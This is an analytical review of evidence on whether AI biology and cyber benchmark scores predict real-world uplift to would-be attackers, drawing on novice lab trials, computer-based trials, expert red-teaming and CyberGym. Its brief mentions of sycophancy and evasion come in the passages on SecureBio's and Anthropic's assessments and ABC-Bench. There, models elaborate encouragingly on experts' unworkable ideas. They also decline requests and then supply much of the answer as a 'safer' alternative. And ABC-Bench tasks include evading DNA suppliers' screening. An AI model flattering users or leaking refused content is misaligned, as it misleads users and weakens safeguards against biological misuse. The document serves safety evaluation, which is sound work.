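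The interviewees proposed several remedies. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Researchers could balance the groups by experience with AI, or let participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. One interviewee suggested that companies that release products in stages let academics compare the people who have access with those still waiting. That would be cheap and would use real customers, but it suits questions about productivity better than those about weapons.

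### Studies that pair a score with a realistic outcome

A trial validates a proxy only if its models also have proxy scores and its outcome is one those scores were meant to predict. Few public studies meet both conditions. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, most public studies of people using AI for biology had participants plan protocols or look up information on a computer. The hands-on laboratory studies were small (ten participants or fewer), brief, or both.

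Two other studies with human participants come close. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a study in which novices took the Virology Capabilities Test with a model's help. The research division of Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study. Outside biology, CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) follows it up with a randomized study of people doing that work with and without an agent.

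| Domain | Study | Date | Proxy | More realistic outcome | Participants | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | Sessions June–August 2025, published February 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and questions on DNA cloning | Hands-on tasks that resemble making a virus | 153 novices | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other OpenAI models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added later |
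| Biology, on a computer | Scale AI's study, as described by Hindustan Times | February 2026 | Models' own scores on the Virology Capabilities Test | Novices' scores on the same test with a model's help | Novices, with about three dozen experts for comparison | Large language models |
| Reproducing research | *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | June 2026 | CORE-Bench | Time taken, and recovery from obstacles, when people reproduce papers | 5 people, 20 papers | AI agents |

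In cybersecurity, testers can have a model work directly on real software, so the comparison doesn't require human participants. This probably makes cyber proxies cheaper to check than biological ones.

These studies do less to validate a score than they appear to in the table. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could use any of the models and switch between them, so the trial links the high-scoring models as a group to one outcome and can't show whether models with higher scores help more. METR points out that giving participants another model adds little cost. But measuring that model's separate effect requires another group of participants, and the existing groups were already too small.

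The computer-based virology comparison examines whether users obtain the information the model can provide, and its outcome is still a test score. The study of reproducing papers found a statistically significant benefit, but five participants were too few to establish whether it held across fields. The study also had no independently verified answers, so it measured how people worked, not whether their results were correct.

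More data on novices may come soon. *Active Site*, a project page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions a new uplift study in 2026 with chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys. The study's results don't seem to be public yet. A second trial with newer models would add a second data point if its tasks and participants were similar enough to compare with the first.

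### When a proxy and a criterion disagree

A high virology score may be a fair description of a model even when a trial finds no gain. The trial is more realistic than the test, but METR describes such trials as measuring a model's maximum capability together with participants' ability to use it. For instance, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could read images. A picture of unhealthy cells might have helped them find the fault, but nobody yet knows whether it would have. If practice or better software would have helped participants get more from the model, the trial underestimates what a patient attacker could get.

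A trial also covers only the pathway it tests. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway to misuse does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied. A proxy test of general virology knowledge could fail to predict success at growing cells and still predict success at another task.

Small numbers can produce a disagreement by themselves. Take the 36% chance that the laboratory trial had of detecting a doubling of the odds. If models did double the odds, a trial of that size would find no significant difference 64% of the time. If they made no difference at all, it would do so about 95% of the time. These two figures are close together, so the result is weak evidence. Someone who began with even odds between a doubling and no effect should still give the doubling a chance of about 40%:

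$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.95}\approx 0.40$$

This figure uses only the fact that the difference wasn't significant. The actual counts lower it somewhat further, because slightly fewer people with models finished than people without them.

Expert opinion is no safer as a standard. Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) to forecast them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues report that respondents predicted completion rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Both figures, and the 15-point gain between them, were far too high. A developer who had validated the virology score by asking experts whether it implied real help for novices would have been told that it did.

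None of this shows that the proxy was right. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Frequent errors from models that beat experts on written questions would be evidence against the test, unless how the novices asked their questions caused the errors.

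## Comparing biology test scores with expert review and computer-based trials

In computer-based trials, a middle step between question sets and laboratory trials, people work with a model on a computer and submit answers or a written plan. These trials don't need a laboratory, so they are cheaper to run and biology has more of them than laboratory trials.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, the most common proxy in this work, has 322 questions. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the standard format, the test-taker sees four to ten statements and must select every true one. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so random guessing would be correct between 0.1% and 6% of the time, depending on the number of statements.

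About three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test and averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but couldn't ask a colleague or an AI model.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all the experts. Anthropic reported 57.4% for its model Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Different testers produced these figures, possibly with different prompts and settings, so the 5.4-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may not reflect a real difference in ability. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard and runs every model under identical configurations, so differences in setup don't affect comparisons between the models it covers.

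Even the best models still get more than a third of the questions wrong, so there is room for their successors to score higher.

### Novices taking the test with a model's help

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the Scale AI study in which novices took this test. The team came from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley.

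Two groups of novices took part. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI models. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks. Each typically did one task under one condition. Time limits for the eight task sets ranged from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for a multi-part virology design exercise. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants could switch between models and compare their answers.

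After statistical adjustment, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues say novices with access were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

Novices with models outscored the internet-only group on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was the 13-hour exercise, where they scored 53.4% and the internet-only group 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Everyone in that exercise had received the key scientific paper at the start, which probably left less for a model to contribute.

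| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | About 44% (o3, tested separately) | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |

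A dash marks a result that the study gives only in a chart or did not collect.

The gain over the internet on the virology test looks solid. The study allotted two participants to each of 60 questions, which suggests about 60 answers per condition. A rough 95% interval for the 22.6-point gain runs from 10 to 35 points. It could be somewhat wider because only ten people gave all those answers.

The comparison with experts is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that novices using models beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. But their lead on the virology test was 5.5 points, and the novices' score, based on 60 answers, is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The novices also had up to 90 minutes for a question that experts had at most 30 minutes to answer, so the experts might have done better with more time.

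According to the study's abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But this figure comes from an AI annotator that read participants' notes and found complaints about refusals from 10.4% of them, so the 89.6% includes anyone who never mentioned the subject.

### Why a model's own score is a poor measure of help

Hindustan Times compared the 28% scored by novices using models with 55% to 61% for models working alone. The 28% figure matches the paper, but the 55% to 61% range does not appear in its text. Hindustan Times gives that range for "the latest models", which the novices didn't have.

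A fairer comparison uses o3, which the novices had. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that o3 scored about twice as high as experts on the test's text-only questions. That fits SecureBio's score of 44% for o3 when the model had to select every correct answer. So the gap between o3 and the novices was about 16 points, not the 27 to 33 that the press figures imply.

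It is still a large gap, given how easy it was to avoid. A novice could have scored around 44% by pasting every question into o3 and submitting whatever came back. If o3's score is the ceiling, the novices captured about 58% of the possible gain over the internet:

$$\frac{27.7-5.1}{44-5.1}\approx 0.58$$

Because the sample is small, the true value could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The conditions also favoured the proxy, because the model and the novice answered the same questions, worded by an expert.

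The other task sets suggest that a developer can't estimate novices' scores by discounting the model's score by about 40%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices with models scored 27.8%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models scored more than twice as high, 49.2%, yet novices scored slightly lower, 25.3%. Part of this may be an artefact, because novices had four hours for each question on Humanity's Last Exam, there were only 18 questions, and a few participants found some of them posted online. Even allowing for that, these results don't support any fixed conversion from a model's score to a novice's.

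Scale AI concludes that risk depends heavily on how people use a model, not only on its capability. The data support this for novices in mid-2025. They don't show which model's test score best predicts how much it helps people, because participants mixed models freely, as did those in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

### Plans that experts grade

In other trials participants write a plan or a laboratory protocol. No answer key exists for these, so experts grade them.

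The first computer-based trials found little benefit from access to an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the trials published since 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with or without a 2023 model and found no significant difference. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild gain, which was not significant after correction for the number of statistical tests. Anthropic found no significant gain in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

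Anthropic's 2025 trial gave a much larger result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and those written with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With groups this small, chance could have affected the result considerably, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for it. The Future of Life Institute listed no other human uplift trial for any of seven developers.

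By 2026 Anthropic was running these trials with biologists who had PhDs. Its system card (the document that reports a model's test results) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which they wrote protocols for a complex virology experiment. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders also counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the experiment fail, and found at least one in every protocol.

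Anthropic has reported the critical failures for three of its models, all of which also have scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks benchmark results, and the other two scores come from Anthropic.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Average critical failures per protocol |
|---|---|---|
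| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 4.3 |

Here each model has its own score and outcome, and the model with the highest score produced the fewest failures. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have nearly the same score and differ by one failure, while Mythos Preview produced only 1.3 fewer failures than Opus 4.5. Three models from one company, with few participants for each, aren't enough to show whether the test predicts protocol quality or the order is partly luck. Results from more models would help, and a developer that already runs both tests could add them with each release.

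In a second trial, experts used Mythos Preview to draft plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found no plan that both gained a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. According to Hindustan Times, one grader said the model had suggested steps that would guarantee failure.

### The threshold-exceedance study

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a far larger trial on an unnamed pre-release model. They first defined who counted as a non-expert, what an attack plan had to cover, and how much improvement would count as "material uplift". Biology participants needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 took part across all four kinds of weapon.

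Each participant received a fictional attacker's profile, a target and a budget, and had six hours to write a plan. There were three groups:

- One group worked without the model on the first day, then had four hours on a second day to revise the same plans with it.
- One worked without the model and then stopped.
- One had the model from the start.

This design separates what Gupta and colleagues call *generative* uplift, where the model helps write a plan from scratch, from *revisionist* uplift, where it helps improve an existing one. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated accuracy, completeness and the chance of success at each stage, and the chance that the whole plan would work.

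A gain on a metric counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, covered at least 10% of the metric's scale, and appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The results section describes their gain as generative and technical, and doesn't name a metric that passed in both comparisons. The developer then added training data and filters aimed at the radiological gains, and the model was below the thresholds when retested.

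Biology showed the least uplift of the four. On average, technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model a 7% chance of releasing the agent as intended. Gupta and colleagues had set the level of concern at 26%, the share of known biological plots in which someone used an agent.

The rule makes it hard to declare uplift, which is a strange choice for a safety test. Each biological plan had roughly 29 metrics, and the correction makes it harder to reach significance on each. With 49 people in the model group and 90 in the combined control group, a gain would need to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being significant in the generative comparison alone. Smaller gains could matter to a real attacker and still count as no material uplift. The study is therefore better evidence against a large effect in biology than against a moderate one.

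It can't validate a benchmark either, because Gupta and colleagues publish no benchmark scores for the model. They suggest that general benchmarks can't predict how uplift varies between kinds of weapon, which may be right, but they don't test it.

Their data do test a different shortcut, having experts rate the model's instructions. Graders rated the instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of cases for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological. The chemical and radiological ratings are almost identical, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. So an expert's rating of a model's output as equal to a specialist's teaching doesn't show that a novice would do better with that output than with a search engine.

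### Do expert red-teamers and benchmarks agree?

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 used both benchmarks and expert review. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology, spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions by hand.

The scientists' impressions mostly matched the high scores. They found the model's reasoning nuanced, and when one of them asked it to propose follow-up experiments, its suggestions largely mirrored an unpublished study. It also interpreted two figures from that study more completely than GPT-5.4 did. But they caught it misreading a paper and defending the mistake until someone pointed it out.

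The model refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out overtly hazardous material. In conversation, it refused so often that two of the scientists couldn't find the limits of its knowledge in their own specialities. SecureBio thought the refusals would probably limit the help available to novices, while experienced people might still gain from high-level direction, a distinction it could not have drawn from the test score.

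Refusals can also distort a benchmark score. On one of SecureBio's agentic task sets, the model declined requests and then supplied much of the answer as a "safer" alternative. Scoring every refusal as zero would understate what a user could get from the model, while dropping refusals from the average may leave too few answers to judge.

Anthropic's evaluators found that its models tended to elaborate encouragingly on experts' unworkable ideas when they should have suggested another approach, according to Hindustan Times. A fixed set of troubleshooting questions would miss this weakness because each question has a correct answer and none involves responding to a user's bad idea. A model can therefore score well and still lead someone further into a mistake.

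None of these assessments measures how closely red-teamers' verdicts agree with benchmark scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reports a virology benchmark, a protocol trial and expert red-teaming in separate sections. SecureBio likewise reports its scores alongside its scientists' impressions. Because SecureBio produced both, the scientists may have known the scores before forming their impressions.

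A proper comparison would have experts rank several models without knowing their names or scores, then check that ranking against the benchmark's. It would need at least four models, because the rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six with three models, but one time in 24 with four. The experts would also need versions of the models that rarely refuse, or their ranking would partly reflect the models' safeguards.

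Finding enough experts may be the harder part. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risk, urges the company to enlist more experts. It also warns that slow, subjective grading may become impractical as models improve. It criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests for CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk, since at least late May 2026.

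## Comparing biology test scores with laboratory trials

Computer-based trials end with a written answer, so they can't show whether the person who wrote it could do what it describes. Laboratory trials can, but few exist. Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial for the nonprofit Active Site is by far the largest.

### The Active Site trial

None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, though half came from biological fields. Most (81%) were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues set them five tasks and gave them goals without instructions. For one task, participants were told only to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked during the eight weeks.

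One group had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and read-only access to forums. The other group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group could ask another person for help, though a real attacker might well do so.

The team chose the models by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory protocols) and a set of DNA cloning scenarios, so the trial also serves as a check on those scores. According to METR, one of the models, o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

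The table compares the success rates the team assumed when planning the trial with the actual rates. The actual rates for single tasks come from Active Site's summary.

| Task | What success required | Assumed: internet / with models | Actual: internet / with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 15 dye dilutions accurate to within 5% | – | 78% / 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | Human cells alive after three rounds of regrowth | 53% / 58% | 55% / 69% |
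| Molecular cloning (core) | Two assembled DNA rings with the correct sequence | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18% / 16% |
| Virus production (core) | A set concentration of a harmless virus | 42% / 63% | 12% / 18% |
| RNA quantification | A measurement within a factor of two of the true value | – | 7% / 10% |
| All three core tasks | | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% |

After the study ended, the team lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original threshold. The team made this change before the analysts knew who had used a model, so it is less worrying than such a late change would normally be.

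Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. Four of 77 people in the model group and five of 76 in the internet group completed them (P = 0.759), so the comparison depends on a few people who happened to succeed at everything. Going by the percentages, about 14 people in the model group produced virus, compared with about nine in the internet group. About 12 in the model group completed the cloning, compared with about 14 in the internet group. Only four people in the model group and five in the internet group did both.

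Access to models came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it (P = 0.059). Those with access also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with access and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately, reasoning that each involves a distinct skill. A standard correction would require a P value below about 0.0125, so this result is only suggestive.

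Cloning was the only task where the model group did worse than the internet group, and the only one with its own benchmark among the three used to choose the models. Participants had to choose among 17 DNA fragments and several reagents, and the chat logs show that the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong reagents, which helps explain the result. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they did not submit a correct request any sooner.

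Counting only finished tasks hides partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group completed each step, except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the earlier steps to reach a later one, so an early lead carries forward. A separate analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

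### Why so few completions weaken the result

The team chose the trial's size based on success rates from pilot simulations. Cell culture went roughly as expected for the internet group, but cloning and virus production were much harder than the pilots and the experts had suggested, so hardly anyone completed all three core tasks.

With so few completions, even a large effect would have been hard to detect. The trial used a one-sided exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would give the model group at least as large a share of the completions. By a rough calculation, with five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the expected number would have been nine or ten.

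Hong and colleagues put the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 73% for a tripling of the odds and 36% for a doubling. The 36% may be too high, because exact tests are strict when events are rare. A rough calculation for this trial gives about 25%.

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with models cutting completion by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half, as well as with no effect. A claim of "no uplift" would need a much narrower interval around 1.

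### What the pooled estimate rules out

Because the main outcome contained so little information, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They assumed that AI models have related effects on different tasks, and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They decided to pool the data this way after seeing how few people had finished, but three alternative versions of the model gave broadly similar results.

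For a "typical" task of this kind, access to models multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access increases the success rate at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimated multiplier is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

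The trial is decent evidence that models available in mid-2025 did not transform what the average novice could do in eight weeks. A fivefold gain is very unlikely, but a twofold gain is plausible. If the internet group's 6.6% is the right baseline, the top of the interval for the core sequence corresponds to about 15% of novices finishing it. Whether a rise from 7% to 15% would matter depends on the threat and can't be determined from the trial.

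The estimate also relies on the easier tasks. Going by the published percentages, micropipetting and cell culture account for more than three-quarters of all successes, so the statistical model's results for harder tasks depend partly on the assumption that AI models help with those tasks about as much as with the easier ones.

A limit on how much models help with one task also does not apply to a whole project. If a project needed four such tasks in a row, and models made each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the project would become about four times as likely to succeed. The trial shows no sign of gains compounding in this way across its three core tasks, probably because of the cloning results, but it was too small to rule out compounding.

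An average can also hide a few people who benefit a great deal, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that gained more than others, such as people with stronger reasoning skills or more experience of using AI, and found none. They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people had succeeded at the other tasks.

### What forecasters had expected

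The experts and superforecasters who overestimated the trial's completion rates did so to different degrees. Parry and colleagues, who surveyed them for the Forecasting Research Institute, give the median forecasts by group:

| Group | Internet only | With models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
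| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 30 biosecurity experts ranked between the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, despite knowing the most about laboratory work, and this is right if the forecasts are judged by completion rates. But the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how easy novices would find the tasks. The ratio of their two forecasts is close to the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence, so they may have been the most accurate about how much models help. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 17 virologists and the ratio is between two medians. The differences between the groups were also not statistically significant, although the ranking held in over 75% of Parry and colleagues' resampled datasets.

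The respondents also estimated how far a laboratory result should change estimates of real harm, which no trial can measure. They forecast the chance that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

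Parry and colleagues then asked what respondents would forecast if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices finished with models and 5% without. The median forecast rose to 0.7%, so respondents thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. The forecast may have moved so little partly because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots would hardly affect.

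### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1. The task took about three days, and everyone had two attempts.

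On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot.

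The Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial had opposite problems. The Los Alamos task was so easy, at least with help, that most people finished it without AI, which left little room for improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, but a task that hard reveals uplift only when the uplift is large. The Active Site trial used such a task, and almost nobody could finish it with AI either.

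Another recommendation, to divide the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, looks more useful. In the Active Site trial, nobody could start producing virus before succeeding with cells, so when someone failed early, the trial gave no information about how they would have done on later steps.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much, and instead record how people use the model and where they fail. Such records can show why a model helped or didn't. In an earlier version of the study, for example, a model with voice and video kept telling people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. But a developer that wants to rule out a gain above some limit needs an estimate of the gain, which detailed observation of ten people can't provide.

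### When skilled staff or robots carry out a model's designs

In some laboratory checks, a model writes a design or protocol, and trained staff or a machine carry it out instead of a novice. These checks test whether the model's knowledge is correct and whether acting on it succeeds. They don't test whether a novice could get that knowledge from the model and follow it properly.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a set of agentic tasks that includes designing DNA fragments, evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Leading models match or exceed experts on it. To test whether the scores carry over to physical work, the developers had OpenAI's o4-mini write a protocol and ran it on a real robot, which assembled the DNA correctly. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) says that the team had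 validated some of the generated protocols in the laboratory. These results show that models can write working protocols. Measuring how often they do would require running a random sample of the protocols, including ones that look wrong.

Participants in the Active Site trial could also use o4-mini, and they did no better at cloning than people without it. The tasks differ, because the novices also had to choose the fragments, grow the DNA in bacteria and purify it. But a model that can direct a robot through DNA assembly can evidently be of little help to a beginner doing related work, and validating a benchmark only against the robot's results would not reveal this.

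RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight leading models on designing DNA segments, working with a benchtop synthesizer (a machine that makes DNA to order in the user's own laboratory) and writing protocols. RAND chose these tasks because they could be bottlenecks for someone building a dangerous virus. Results varied between models, but all eight designed biologically coherent segments in some attempts. This partial success is more dangerous when the user is a trained biologist who can throw away the bad designs. The novices in the cloning task often couldn't tell which of the model's sequences were wrong.

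Automation could make the missing links less important. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that installs robot-run laboratories, had a model design experiments, read the results and design the next ones. These checks would be close to the right criterion for an attacker with access to such a laboratory, but nearer to an upper limit for someone working alone at a bench.

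### Laboratory trials with 2026 models

There seem to be no published results from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the Active Site trial for controlled evidence on laboratory tasks. It contrasts that trial with the Scale AI study's figure of 4.16 for computer-based tasks, and infers that models may help much more with digital work than with physical work. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it should be compared with the trial's odds ratio of about 1.8 for cell culture, where the trial found its clearest benefit, rather than with the trial's 1.42. This comparison still shows a larger benefit for computer-based tasks, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

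The *Beam Model Technical Report* from November says that Reflection, the company behind Beam, is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For Beam, Reflection ran a small exercise on paper, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model. The Beam group's plans scored lower on a 14-indicator rubric. Because both groups had a model, the comparison can show whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available, but not whether either model is more useful than a search engine.

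Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts of a repeat of the Active Site trial in 2026. After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent expected 7% of novices with models to finish, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that the 2025 trial could only place the true rate for mid-2025 models between about 2% and 13%. Respondents probably anchored on the published figure. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have kept rising, but nobody has tested whether models with higher scores help novices more in the laboratory.

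### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of the trial argue that it should have studied people with a few years of training instead of novices. Trained people know what to ask a model, notice when an answer is wrong, and may need help with only one or two steps. They should benefit from a better model well before novices do, so developers who wait for a trial to show that novices can finish will get the warning late. The argument has some historical support, since Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had members with scientific training.

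One reply is that novices far outnumber trained virologists. If there are ten thousand novices for every virologist, and both are equally likely to want to cause harm, virologists pose the greater total risk only if each is more than ten thousand times as likely to succeed. Only about 6% of the novices tested completed even the three harmless core tasks, so a novice's chance of completing a real weapon could be close enough to zero to make that ratio plausible.

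Which participants a trial needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, and half of the participants came from biological fields, so the trial's participants were roughly the right people for that claim. The trial can't support a claim about trained scientists or well-resourced groups. Prior experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much models helped with cell culture, but 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so there were hardly any experienced people to compare.

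METR's account, by one of the trial's senior authors, accepts that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat and calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. It also suggests that the result is some evidence about other threats, because models' benchmark scores correlate strongly across fields. But those scores measure what models know, so the correlation doesn't show that people's gains correlate too. Experts may gain more from the same model, which is the reason for testing them separately.

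Experts differ far more than novices do, which makes it harder to form two comparable groups. Researchers could instead have each expert do one task with a model and a matched task without it, in random order, and compare that person's two results. The weakness of this design is that experts who use the model first carry what they learn from it into the task without it.

Repeating the Active Site tasks with people who have a year or two of bench experience would avoid that problem and make an effect of AI easier to detect. If 30% of them could finish without AI, a trial with the same number of participants would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, more than twice the chance with novices.

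## Comparing cyber test scores with results on real software

Researchers can check cyber test scores by having a model look for flaws in software that people use every day. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, but few used models that also had comparable test scores, and hardly any gave two models the same time and money.

### From exercises to live systems

Cyber evaluations run from short exercises to work on systems that people depend on.

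| Type of test | Realism it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | The model has to act, and a computer can check the result | The target is small, and the model knows that it contains a flaw |
| Reproducing a known vulnerability | Real programs, often with hundreds of thousands of lines of code | The model usually gets a description of the flaw, and often only has to cause a crash |
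| Cyber range | Many steps across several machines, where one failure can end the attempt | The builders put the flaws there, and usually nobody defends the network |
| Authorized work on live systems or current software | Unknown flaws, irrelevant detail, false leads, and no guarantee that there is anything to find | The owners know about the test, and defenders seldom respond as they would to an attack |

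*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely used benchmarks for known vulnerabilities. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the standard setting, a model gets a program's source code and a short description of the flaw, then writes an input meant to trigger it. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

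OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when it was given the description and 3.5% when it wasn't. Someone attacking current software has no such description.

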